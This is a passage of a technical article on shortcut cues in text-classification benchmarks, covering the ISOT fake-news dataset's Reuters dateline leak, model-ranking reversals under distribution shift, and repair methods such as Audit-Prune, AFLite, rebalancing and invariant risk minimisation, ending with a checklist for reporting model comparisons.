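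DistilBERT's prior-matched F1 of 0.689 is still poor, not much better than the 0.63 from labeling every report as fake. Its precision and recall imply that it labels about 77% of the genuine world-news reports as fake.

Prior-matched F1 still uses each model's original decision threshold, the score above which it calls an article fake. DistilBERT's F1 on the new topics is low largely because this threshold no longer suits the data. With the best possible threshold, it would rise from 0.26 to 0.80, and the linear model's lead would shrink from 55 points to 9. But finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a developer may not have.

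Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. One sorts the articles from the highest "fake" score to the lowest, computes the precision of the list down to each fake article, and averages these values. Precision falls when fake articles become rarer, even if the model separates the classes just as well, so Verma is wrong to treat this measure as unaffected by class proportions too. Some of the linear model's 5.2-point drop is therefore due to the new proportions. AUC doesn't have this problem, and it falls by only 1.2 points for the linear model and 3.5 for DistilBERT. Both models were tested on the same set, so either measure compares them fairly.

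Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT with five random seeds, and the reversal held in every run. DistilBERT's average precision on the new topics had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. The best run reached 0.923, still below the linear model's 0.948.

### What failed in the topic test

Verma concludes that DistilBERT's performance fell further than the linear model's when the publishers' style stopped predicting the label because DistilBERT had learned that style more thoroughly. The errors don't fit this explanation well. Reuters wrote the real articles in both the training and test sets, so its general house style should still have marked the world-news reports as real. DistilBERT caught nearly all the fake articles, and almost all its mistakes were on Reuters reports. It seems to have learned something narrower, perhaps how Reuters covers US politics, and treated most other articles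 as fake.

We also learn little about the Reuters tag from this experiment, because neither model received it. World-news reports open with the same kind of dateline, so leaving the tag in would probably have kept both scores high. Verma reports neither of the tests that would show what happens when the tag fails: training on articles with their datelines and testing on articles without them, or swapping the openings as described earlier.

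Two differences in the models' inputs might also have contributed. The linear model received only letters, while DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits. Punctuation can be part of a publisher's style, so a model that receives it can learn more cues that fail later. The extra input could therefore have hurt DistilBERT, although Verma argues that it favours DistilBERT and so can't explain why it did worse. Training DistilBERT on letters alone would show whether the extra input mattered.

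The second difference is input length. DistilBERT received at most 256 tokens, so for many articles it had only the opening, while the linear model had the whole text. Doubling the limit changed DistilBERT's F1 on the random split from 0.9993 to 0.9994. Verma takes this to rule out truncation as the explanation, but did not repeat the topic test with the longer limit, and the end of an article might matter more on new topics than on familiar ones.

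Verma acknowledges several other limits. Topic, publication and time of collection vary together across the subject categories, so the test can't separate their effects. It also used only one transformer, trained for two passes through the data without tuning its settings. This model did worse under this shift, but a larger model or one trained differently might not.

The result was very different when Verma split the data by date, training both models on earlier articles and testing them on later ones. DistilBERT stayed ahead, with a prior-matched F1 of 0.9985 against 0.9914. The publishers' habits changed little over the period, so whatever the models had learned still worked. On this corpus, splitting by date would have hidden the problem, although researchers often recommend it as a more realistic test.

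### Validation scores gave no warning

In the topic test, Verma took the validation set from the training subjects, because a developer with no labels for the new subjects would have to do the same. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, slightly higher than on the random split, while its F1 on the new topics was 0.259. The same thing happened with all five seeds. This validation set contained the same cues as the training set, just as the test set in a random split does.

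Adding a few counterexamples to the validation set may not be enough to choose a model's settings reliably. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines methods for correcting models that rely on a cue. In most of its datasets, each group of items that went against the cue had only two samples. Validation scores were well above the final test scores, and for the more complex cues, choosing settings by validation score sometimes gave the wrong ones. If developers try enough settings, one version of the model will get both samples right by luck.

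### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact has rated. The three lowest of its six ratings counted as fake and the three highest as real. The models trained on all of the cleaned ISOT articles and then classified 1,267 statements:

| Model | AUC on LIAR |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.540 |
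| Passive-aggressive | 0.562 |
| DistilBERT | 0.569 |

None of the three models was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56.35% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and with 553 fake and 714 real statements, the standard error near that value is about 0.016, so the models seem to rank the statements slightly better than chance. The improvement is too small to be useful, and DistilBERT's return to first place means little.

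This is strong evidence that a score of 0.99 on ISOT doesn't measure a general ability to recognise false claims, but it is weaker evidence about why. LIAR statements average 18 words, against 415 for ISOT articles, so the models were tested on a new kind of text as well as new sources. Verma checked that every statement contained at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, but one familiar word is a weak requirement. A classifier trained on LIAR itself would have been a helpful comparison, because the wording of a short claim may contain little evidence about its truth. Verma suggests repeating the test on full articles from another collection.

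### Splits without shared key words

*Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2018) tested whether classifiers relied on key words by building test sets that contained none of the key words from the training data. It used abstracts of scientific papers in 127 subject categories and two sets of IMDB reviews, one with five ratings and one with two.

Their method has three steps:

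1. Train naive Bayes on the whole dataset and list the words and phrases most strongly tied to each class.
2. Within each class, link every document to the listed terms it contains. Documents that share a term, directly or through a chain of other documents, form a cluster.
3. Put the largest cluster in the training set and all the others in the test set.

In the abstracts on information retrieval, for instance, "recommender systems" was in the training set and "search engines" in the test set. Most ordinary words still appeared in both. The researchers also made a random split with about the same proportions. The table gives accuracies on the random split first, then on the split without shared key words. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text word by word, and a BiLSTM does so in both directions.

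| Model | Scientific abstracts | IMDB, five ratings | IMDB, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.2 → 40.6 | 60.0 → 41.9 | 90.5 → 80.6 |
| fastText | 66.8 → 43.8 | 57.9 → 45.1 | 88.5 → 80.5 |
| LSTM | 65.0 → 45.3 | 64.6 → 48.6 | 90.6 → 81.9 |
| BiLSTM | 67.8 → 46.5 | 64.8 → 48.9 | 91.4 → 83.1 |
| BiLSTM with adaptive word dropout | 67.2 → 49.1 | 64.0 → 52.6 | 91.2 → 86.0 |

On the abstracts, logistic regression and the LSTM are nearly tied on the random split, but the LSTM leads by almost five points when the key words change. fastText drops from ahead of the LSTM to behind it. The simpler models lose more here, whereas the transformer lost more on ISOT, so larger networks do not always depend more on cues.

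Part of the LSTM's advantage may come from the word vectors that the neural networks started with. Sachan and colleagues had trained these vectors, without labels, on the texts of both the training set and the test set, so the vectors could place a key word missing from the training set close to a familiar one with a similar meaning. Logistic regression did not use these vectors, and a word that never occurred in training had no effect on its predictions.

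The ranking reverses most consistently in the last two rows. Adaptive word dropout randomly hides words during training, and hides the most influential ones more often, so the network has to learn from the rest of the text. It scored slightly lower than the ordinary BiLSTM on all three random splits, so a developer using only a random split would have rejected it. But it scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on all three splits without shared key words.

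Most of the key words in this experiment are legitimate evidence, since an abstract that mentions "information retrieval" probably is about that subject. The experiment therefore tests how well models handle new vocabulary, not whether they rely on shortcut cues. The new test sets may also be harder because their documents come from outside the main cluster and are shorter, averaging 140 words per abstract compared with 162 in the training set.

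### Accuracy on the line

These reversals contrast with a well-known finding about image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. Nearly all scored lower on the shifted data, but their ranking hardly changed.

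The researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other, and the points lay close to a straight line once they rescaled both axes with the *probit* function Φ⁻¹. This function converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, which stretches out differences near 100%. R², which measures how well a line fits (1 is perfect), was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the picture collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing the settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it.

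Miller and colleagues also give a simple theory. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the features in each follow a normal distribution around its own mean. In the shifted data, the distance between the classes is α times as large and the spread is γ times as large, and the means also move in a random direction. If there are many features, then for any linear classifier

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

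With α/γ = 0.7, a model that is 90% accurate on ordinary data should be about 82% accurate on the shifted data, and one that is 99% accurate should drop to about 95%, so their ranking stays the same.

The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. In a high-dimensional space, a shift in a random direction will hardly affect any particular classifier. The assumption fails when a shortcut cue stops working, because the data change in exactly the feature that the classifiers use.

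Even for images, accuracy on the original test set did not always have a linear relationship with accuracy on the shifted one. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on them followed a different line, with a smaller gap between the two test sets. This suggests that some of the usual drop comes from fitting the training collection, as it might for fine-tuned and prompted text classifiers.

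### When the order should reverse

A small model shows which differences between classifiers survive a shift. Suppose a classifier follows the cue on a share u of the items and labels the others from their content with accuracy a. If the cue is right with probability c, the classifier's accuracy is

A = uc + (1 − u)a

The example below compares three hypothetical classifiers on a benchmark where the cue predicts the correct label 99% of the time and on new data where it does so half the time.

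| Classifier | Follows the cue on | Accuracy on other items | Accuracy on benchmark | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% of items | 80% | 89.5% | 65% |
| Second | 50% of items | 90% | 94.5% | 70% |
| Third | 90% of items | 80% | 97.1% | 53% |

The second classifier uses content better than the first and scores higher on both test sets. The third uses content no better than the first but follows the cue more often, so it scores higher than the first on the benchmark and lower on the new data. Relying more on the cue raises accuracy when c is above a and lowers it when c is below a. The ranking can therefore stay the same if the classifiers rely on the cue equally or if the cue still works. It also stayed the same when researchers removed a cue from TruthfulQA, a benchmark covered in the next section.

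*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives a more formal version of this argument for linear classifiers. Three conditions together are enough to break the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift. The classifier must give noticeable weight to irrelevant features, the shift must move those features against their weights, and the classifier's margins must be small enough for this movement to change its predictions.

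Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals in existing datasets. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) One dataset contains abstracts of scientific papers, with training and test data from different periods. They fine-tuned a very small BERT model to sort the abstracts into 172 subject categories, using several training methods with ten seeds each, and measured its accuracy on both periods after every pass through the training data. The versions that were most accurate on the training period were not the most accurate on the test period.

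This result may have little to do with cues in the text. Some of the training methods adjust for how common each category is, and the popularity of research subjects changes over time. A method that improves accuracy on the new proportions could easily reduce it somewhat on the old ones.

Teney and colleagues criticize earlier studies more generally because researchers often train every model for the same length of time or keep only the versions with the highest in-distribution scores. Either choice excludes models that have somewhat lower in-distribution accuracy but do better after a shift. When Teney and colleagues limited their own tissue-slide results to models trained for the same length of time, the inverse pattern disappeared from the plot.

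### Does a preserved ranking show that models avoid shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, disagree with researchers who had taken the straight lines as a sign that harmful cues are rare in practice. They derive conditions under which shifted data can reveal that a model relies on a cue, and show that when these conditions hold, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the standard shifted benchmarks do show one, so they probably don't change the cue enough to test whether models rely on it. An example from text is the split of ISOT by date, where the old cues still worked, so both models kept their high scores and their order.

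Dismissing every benchmark with a positive correlation as unsuitable risks circular reasoning, because no result could then count as evidence that models had avoided a cue. It would be safer to establish separately that the cue has stopped predicting the label, for example by training a classifier on the cue alone and testing it on the shifted data. If that classifier fails and the full models still keep their order, the result is evidence about whether the models relied on the cue. The 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change the relationships between cues and labels.

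Model rankings can also reverse on some groups of items even when the overall correlation is positive. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches a shifted test set for a subset where models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. For one of their datasets, CivilComments (the toxic and non-toxic comments described earlier), they trained 710 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The correlation was positive across the whole shifted set of 52,823 comments, but −0.3 or lower in a subset of 25,000.

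A program that searches for a negative correlation is likely to find one somewhere, so the size of the subset is not enough evidence. The researchers therefore used some models to choose the subset and others to measure the correlation. Randomly chosen items kept the positive correlation, and the items that models most often got wrong showed hardly any, so the subsets are not just collections of difficult items. Still, a correlation of −0.3 is weak and doesn't identify the cue responsible. The chest X-ray result is much stronger, with a correlation of 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset of about three-quarters of the items. On a set of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset had only 6% of the items.

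Several methods try to avoid the cost of collecting new labels by estimating a model's shifted accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled data, such as how confident it is. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of these methods, found that they fail on datasets where a strong cue separates the groups. Where there was no such cue, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance averaged 0.64 to 0.79. DistilBERT's near-perfect validation scores on ISOT suggest why the methods fail when a cue is strong, since nothing in the familiar data showed that the model would fail. Comparing classifiers on data with a strong cue requires labelled texts in which the cue no longer works.

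## Repairing a benchmark whose openings leak the label

### Stripping or masking the opening

The easiest way to repair an opening that leaks the label is to delete it. A developer writes a rule that recognises the cue, such as a dateline, and removes it from every training and test text. The dataset keeps all its items and labels.

The rule must not leave anything that marks the class. If it turns "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - Senators voted" into "- Senators voted", the dash becomes the cue. Replacing the agency's name with a neutral word such as "SOURCE" doesn't help if only real articles contain that word. Repeating the three-word test after the edit, counting punctuation marks as words, would reveal both mistakes.

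Deleting the first three words of every text avoids the need for such a rule, but it also deletes legitimate evidence such as "Terrible service". *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves more generally that, in linear models with fewer training examples than features, no relationship between a spurious feature and the label can guarantee that removing the feature will lower the error.

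If stripping lowers a score only slightly, the texts may contain a real signal, or other leaks may remain. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, describes a study of 33,158 UK employment-tribunal claims in which researchers removed language that revealed the outcome. Their predictions became only negligibly worse, and Ovcharov concludes that the remaining text contained a real signal. Stripping the Reuters tag from ISOT also lowered the score very little, but that was because many other traces of the publishers remained.

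### Dropping the items that the opening gives away

Filtering removes items that the three-word classifier labels correctly and leaves the remaining texts unchanged. The developer splits the dataset into parts and labels each part with a classifier trained on the others (*cross-validation*), so that no classifier labels items it was trained on.

Dropping every item that the three-word classifier labels correctly would reverse the cue instead of removing it. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews in two equally common classes, and the classifier gets 700 right. It gets the remaining 300 wrong, so a program that gave the opposite answers would score 100% on them. To bring the classifier down to 50%, we would have to keep the 300 errors and only 300 of the items it gets right, which removes 40% of the dataset.

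*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, a widely used filter. It takes numerical representations of the texts from a pretrained network, trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the items they predict most reliably, and repeats. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues applied AFLite to four test sets, filtering with each of 18 networks. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with the strongest network, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

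The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering network. Some of this was noise, because the scores were now so close. But the filtered sets also contained too many items on which human annotators had disagreed, and they were especially hard for models built on the same network as the filter. A three-word classifier removes items for a narrower reason, so it would probably cause less severe versions of these problems.

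Filtering may also work only against the model used for it. Ovcharov studied 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time from the options alone, against 25% for guessing. Ovcharov showed it each item's options eight times in random order and dropped the items it got right at least five times. Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, as in the example of the 300 reviews. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on them from the options alone.

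Most of the other models did little better than chance, so the remaining leak mattered mainly for a few strong ones. GPT-5.6 may have recognised which option was good law, and a three-word opening rarely contains enough information to show that. Still, a dataset filtered with a linear three-word classifier should also be tested with a transformer.

### TruthfulQA and its opening negations

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) developed a more careful filter and tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The version they used has 790 questions, and for each one a model must choose between a true and a false answer. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that you grow watermelons in your stomach.

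The researchers described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges with words such as "probably", how many words it has, how long they are on average, and how varied they are. A logistic regression using only these features, and not the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715.

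About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A rule that called an answer true only if it opened this way would be right about 60% of the time. Removing features from the classifier gives a better idea of what the opening adds:

| Features used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| All except the opening negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |
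| All except the number of negations | 62.5% | 0.641 |
| Neither negation feature | 58.2% | 0.592 |

The opening negation adds nothing when the classifier already has the negation count, because the count includes it. Without the count, the opening negation raises the AUC from 0.592 to 0.641. Adding the count instead raises the AUC to 0.714, so the opening negation alone provides about two-fifths of the improvement available from negation. The other four features also predict the label slightly.

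A classifier that sees only an answer's first three words could use openers such as "No", "Nothing" and "There is no". Namjoo and colleagues did not train one, but they found that "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, and "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. These counts also include negations later in the answer.

It is debatable whether an opening "No" is a shortcut cue here. Many of the questions are about things that don't happen, so a denial is often correct, and changing "No" to "Yes" could make a true answer false. The negation is legitimate evidence for a model that uses it together with the question, but a model that simply favored denials, whatever the question, would also score well. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate in these answers, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, the form of an answer shouldn't be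 such a strong clue to whether it is true.

### The Audit-Prune loop

Their filter, Audit-Prune, removes question-and-answer pairs until the six features hardly predict the label. It gives each pair i the score

b_i = Σ |β_f| · |Δ_i,f|

Here Δ_i,f is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is the classifier's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. For example, suppose true answers generally have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. A pair whose true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations but one lower on words scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Word count is left out because the pair differs on it in the opposite direction from the dataset.

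The procedure is:

1. Fit the classifier to the current pairs and measure its AUC by cross-validation, keeping the two answers to each question together.
2. If the AUC is above the target of 0.53, remove the pair with the highest score and return to step 1.
3. Once the AUC reaches the target, go through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing it above 0.53.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more pairs can return.

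Refitting after each removal matters because the classifier may rely on different features in the remaining pairs. When the researchers scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With refitting, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including the 89 restored at the end. The AUC fell to 0.528 and the accuracy to 52.2%. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average AUC of 0.715, so the improvement came from which pairs were removed.

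AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs. This comparison favours Audit-Prune, which was designed to lower the measure used to judge it. Audit-Prune's 0.528 is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same pairs they had chosen to make it small.

To test the effect on training, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new question-and-answer pairs with the cues reversed. The false answers were longer and hedged, and opened with a negation, while the true ones were short, plain statements. They then trained nine classifiers on language models' representations of TruthfulQA answers. Training on the cleaned pairs instead of the full set significantly improved five of the nine on the reversed test. One based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing. On another 131 pairs written without reversed cues, none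 of the nine changed significantly.

A classifier that used only the six features chose the wrong answer in all 131 reversed pairs, even after training on the cleaned data. It still relied slightly on the old cues, and the cues in these pairs were strong enough for that to determine its answer. Audit-Prune reduces the cues' average effect but can still leave a model vulnerable to errors when the cues are extreme.

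The cleaned benchmark ranks models in much the same order as the full one. For 14 open-weight models, the Spearman correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Some agreement is inevitable because the smaller set is part of the larger one, so the researchers also drew 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. The rankings on these subsets had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full ranking, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. The change in ranking is therefore within the range that removing random pairs would produce. All 14 models are far behind current ones, so this result is weak evidence about whether today's leading models would keep their order.

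Audit-Prune changed the mix of subjects more noticeably. It kept all 11 pairs in one category about confusions of location and 78 of the 100 general misconceptions, but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing will happen, and the filter removes that type of answer. The smaller benchmark therefore tests some kinds of misconception much less than the original.

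### Rebalancing openings across labels

Developers rebalance a benchmark to make each opening equally common with every label. They can drop texts, add new ones, or give some texts more weight in training. Reweighting keeps every text but can make training depend on very few of them. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that in SNLI, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 training items labelled "contradiction" and 13 with the other two labels. For contradiction to have one third of the total weight for this word, each of the 13 items would need about 364 times the weight of each of the 2,368.

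Dropping articles to balance ISOT would leave too few real ones. Only about nine fake articles have the Reuters tag and about 170 real ones lack it, so a set with classes of equal size and the tag equally common in both would contain fewer than 200 real articles.

Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI and two other datasets to balance thousands of words at once, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the balanced data. To detect bias, they compared the model's accuracy on items where a word had its usual label with its accuracy on items where it didn't. The bias decreased somewhat, but the evidence for it was still strong. Balancing single words also strengthened the association between some pairs of words and the labels. Someone who balances the first word of each text should therefore check whether the first two or three words together have become more predictive.

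Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the data generally improved performance, while removing a feature directly from a model's representation could reduce it. Features that the label partly depends on, such as negation in natural language inference, remained in the representation after balancing because the model used them in combination with other features.

### Matched pairs

Another way to balance a dataset is to write pairs of texts with the same opening and different labels. If every opening occurs equally often with each label, a three-word classifier can do no better than chance on the dataset as a whole. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe a similar design in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, where each question comes with two pictures that require different answers.

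Writing such pairs is expensive, and the edits can introduce new cues or change the correct label. Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options in the judges' examination, and the score without the questions was then 16.8%. This is so far below the 25% expected from guessing that a model could raise its score by avoiding the options that look right.

Namjoo and colleagues ran into the labelling problem when they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for false answers that opened with a negation. In early attempts, the negation often made the answer true. For example, it is correct to deny that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Only 131 of 240 candidate pairs passed the checks on form, truth and duplication.

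*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) automates the rewriting. The method looks for texts whose important words and word positions differ most from those of the other class. Including positions should help it find cues in openings. GPT-3.5-Turbo then writes several alternatives with the same label, and the method keeps the one least likely to contain a shortcut. The paper reports F1 gains of 3.5% on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 6.5% on SNLI and MultiNLI, over the best earlier methods that needed no prior knowledge of the bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo also checked whether the evidence still supported or refuted each rewritten claim, so it could have missed its own mistakes.

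### Collecting each class from the same sources

Collecting real and fake articles from the same outlets would prevent a cue like the Reuters tag from arising. Fact-checkers would have to label each article individually, and reliable agencies would supply few fake ones. The proportion of fake articles would also have to be similar for every outlet, or an outlet's style would still help predict the label.

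Adding a second source can make matters worse, as *When More is Less* (2023) found with data from different hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of the hospital to predict the disease. Equalising the disease's frequency across hospitals often improved results for the group on which the model did worst, but not always. Discarding data to achieve this balance did some of the harm, and balancing helped more consistently when the researchers held dataset size fixed.

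Taking both classes from a single source doesn't guarantee that they will look alike. Claude wrote nearly all of the 131 pairs that have no reversed cues, and it wrote the true and false answers to each question together. The six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA still chose the true answer in 59.5% of these pairs.

### Changing the training objective

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) leaves the texts unchanged and penalises a model for using features whose reliability varies. It needs training data divided into groups, called environments, in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees. The usual version minimises

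Σ [R_e + λ · (dR_e/dw)²]

where R_e is the average loss in environment e when all the model's scores are multiplied by w, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a cue predicts the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of the same size. A model trained on both together, with only this cue, gives it a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The best weight would be 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so smaller scores would reduce the loss in the first and larger scores would reduce it in the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scale of the scores is therefore nonzero in both environments, and the penalty pushes the model away from the cue. A feature that is equally reliable in both environments incurs no penalty.

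Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three kinds of shortcut. In the first, they inserted words tied to the label, such as "moon" and "sun", throughout each text. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they inserted nothing but selected texts so that the label correlated with an existing feature, such as the length of an AG News article. They trained a linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT, then tested it on data where the cue suggested the wrong label. The table gives accuracies for ordinary training first, then for IRM.

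| Shortcut | Amazon: is a review helpful? | AG News: topic | IMDB: film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word tied to the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selected texts | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but lost 2 to 12 points on data where the cue still worked. It also helped on Bias in Bios, where the researchers made gender match a profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. With the match reversed in the test data, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%.

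These results come from favourable conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the training texts in the first experiment and 25% in Bias in Bios, which made the content less useful relative to the cue. In a separate search over settings, they added no wrong labels to the AG News texts with inserted words, and IRM with its usual penalty scored 73.3% on the shifted test, compared with 80.7% for ordinary training. With a hidden common cause, ordinary training beat IRM at every penalty and noise level in that search, apparently because the cue was less misleading there than in the main experiment. The researchers also chose the penalty using accuracy on shifted data, which a developer may not have.

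Actor names planted in film reviews were harder to suppress. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A mild penalty reduced the drop to 14.6 points and slightly raised overall accuracy on the shifted test. A strong penalty reduced the drop to 4.9 points but lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. The 4.9 points are an average of two opposite effects. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive reviews, so the model had partly learned to predict the opposite of the label associated with the name.

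IRM can't help when the cue is equally strong in every environment, as it would be in two random halves of ISOT or two periods in which Reuters used the same dateline. Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier researchers found limited benefits from using MultiNLI's natural genres as environments, and better results from building environments around a known bias. A developer who knows the cue that well could often delete it, so IRM is most useful for cues spread through the text.

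### Does balancing remove useful knowledge?

Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default meanings, and they object to balancing for the same reason. A person asked who the president of the United States is assumes that the question is about the present, although it could be about 2019 or a television series. A model trained on data with every cue balanced away could not learn to make that assumption.

They also doubt that balancing can keep up with better models. The first models tested on HellaSwag, a filtered set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. The later models may rely on subtler cues or may be better at the task, and we can't tell which from these scores alone.

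Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, where developers have good reason to stop a model from learning a default. The results of Joshi and colleagues suggest a further reply, since models kept useful features after balancing and learned to combine them with others.

The objection is also weaker for test sets. Removing superstition questions from TruthfulQA doesn't remove knowledge from the models tested on it, though the score then covers less of that knowledge. Balancing is most justified for features that should never affect the label, such as an agency's tag. For features like negation, reporting results on both the original test and a balanced version loses less information than replacing the original.

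Schwartz and Stanovsky's proposals include training data with more negation and sarcasm, models that can decline to answer, and prompting instead of large-scale fine-tuning. A model that can decline would be useful when, in the opening of a review, the reviewer says only that the film was surprising. Prompting avoids learning cues from a large training set, but Tang and colleagues found that worked examples in a prompt can reintroduce them.

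### What to report with a model comparison

1. **Data:** State where each class came from, who or what assigned the labels, and how you removed duplicates.
2. **Input:** Show the first words exactly as each model receives them. Give the length limit and anything the software deletes.
3. **Baselines:** Report the majority baseline and scores for k = 1, 3, 10 and all words, using the same split and kind of classifier.
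4. **Differences:** Give a confidence interval for the gap between models, the number of items that only one of them gets right, and the variation across random seeds.
5. **Cue removed:** Score every model again with the suspected cue deleted or swapped, and include a control edit of the same size.
6. **Shifted data:** Include a test on which a classifier trained on the cue alone fails, and report its class proportions.
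7. **Repairs:** Name the model or features used for filtering, list the losses by category, and compare the new ranking with rankings on random subsets of the same size. Publish scores on the original test as well.
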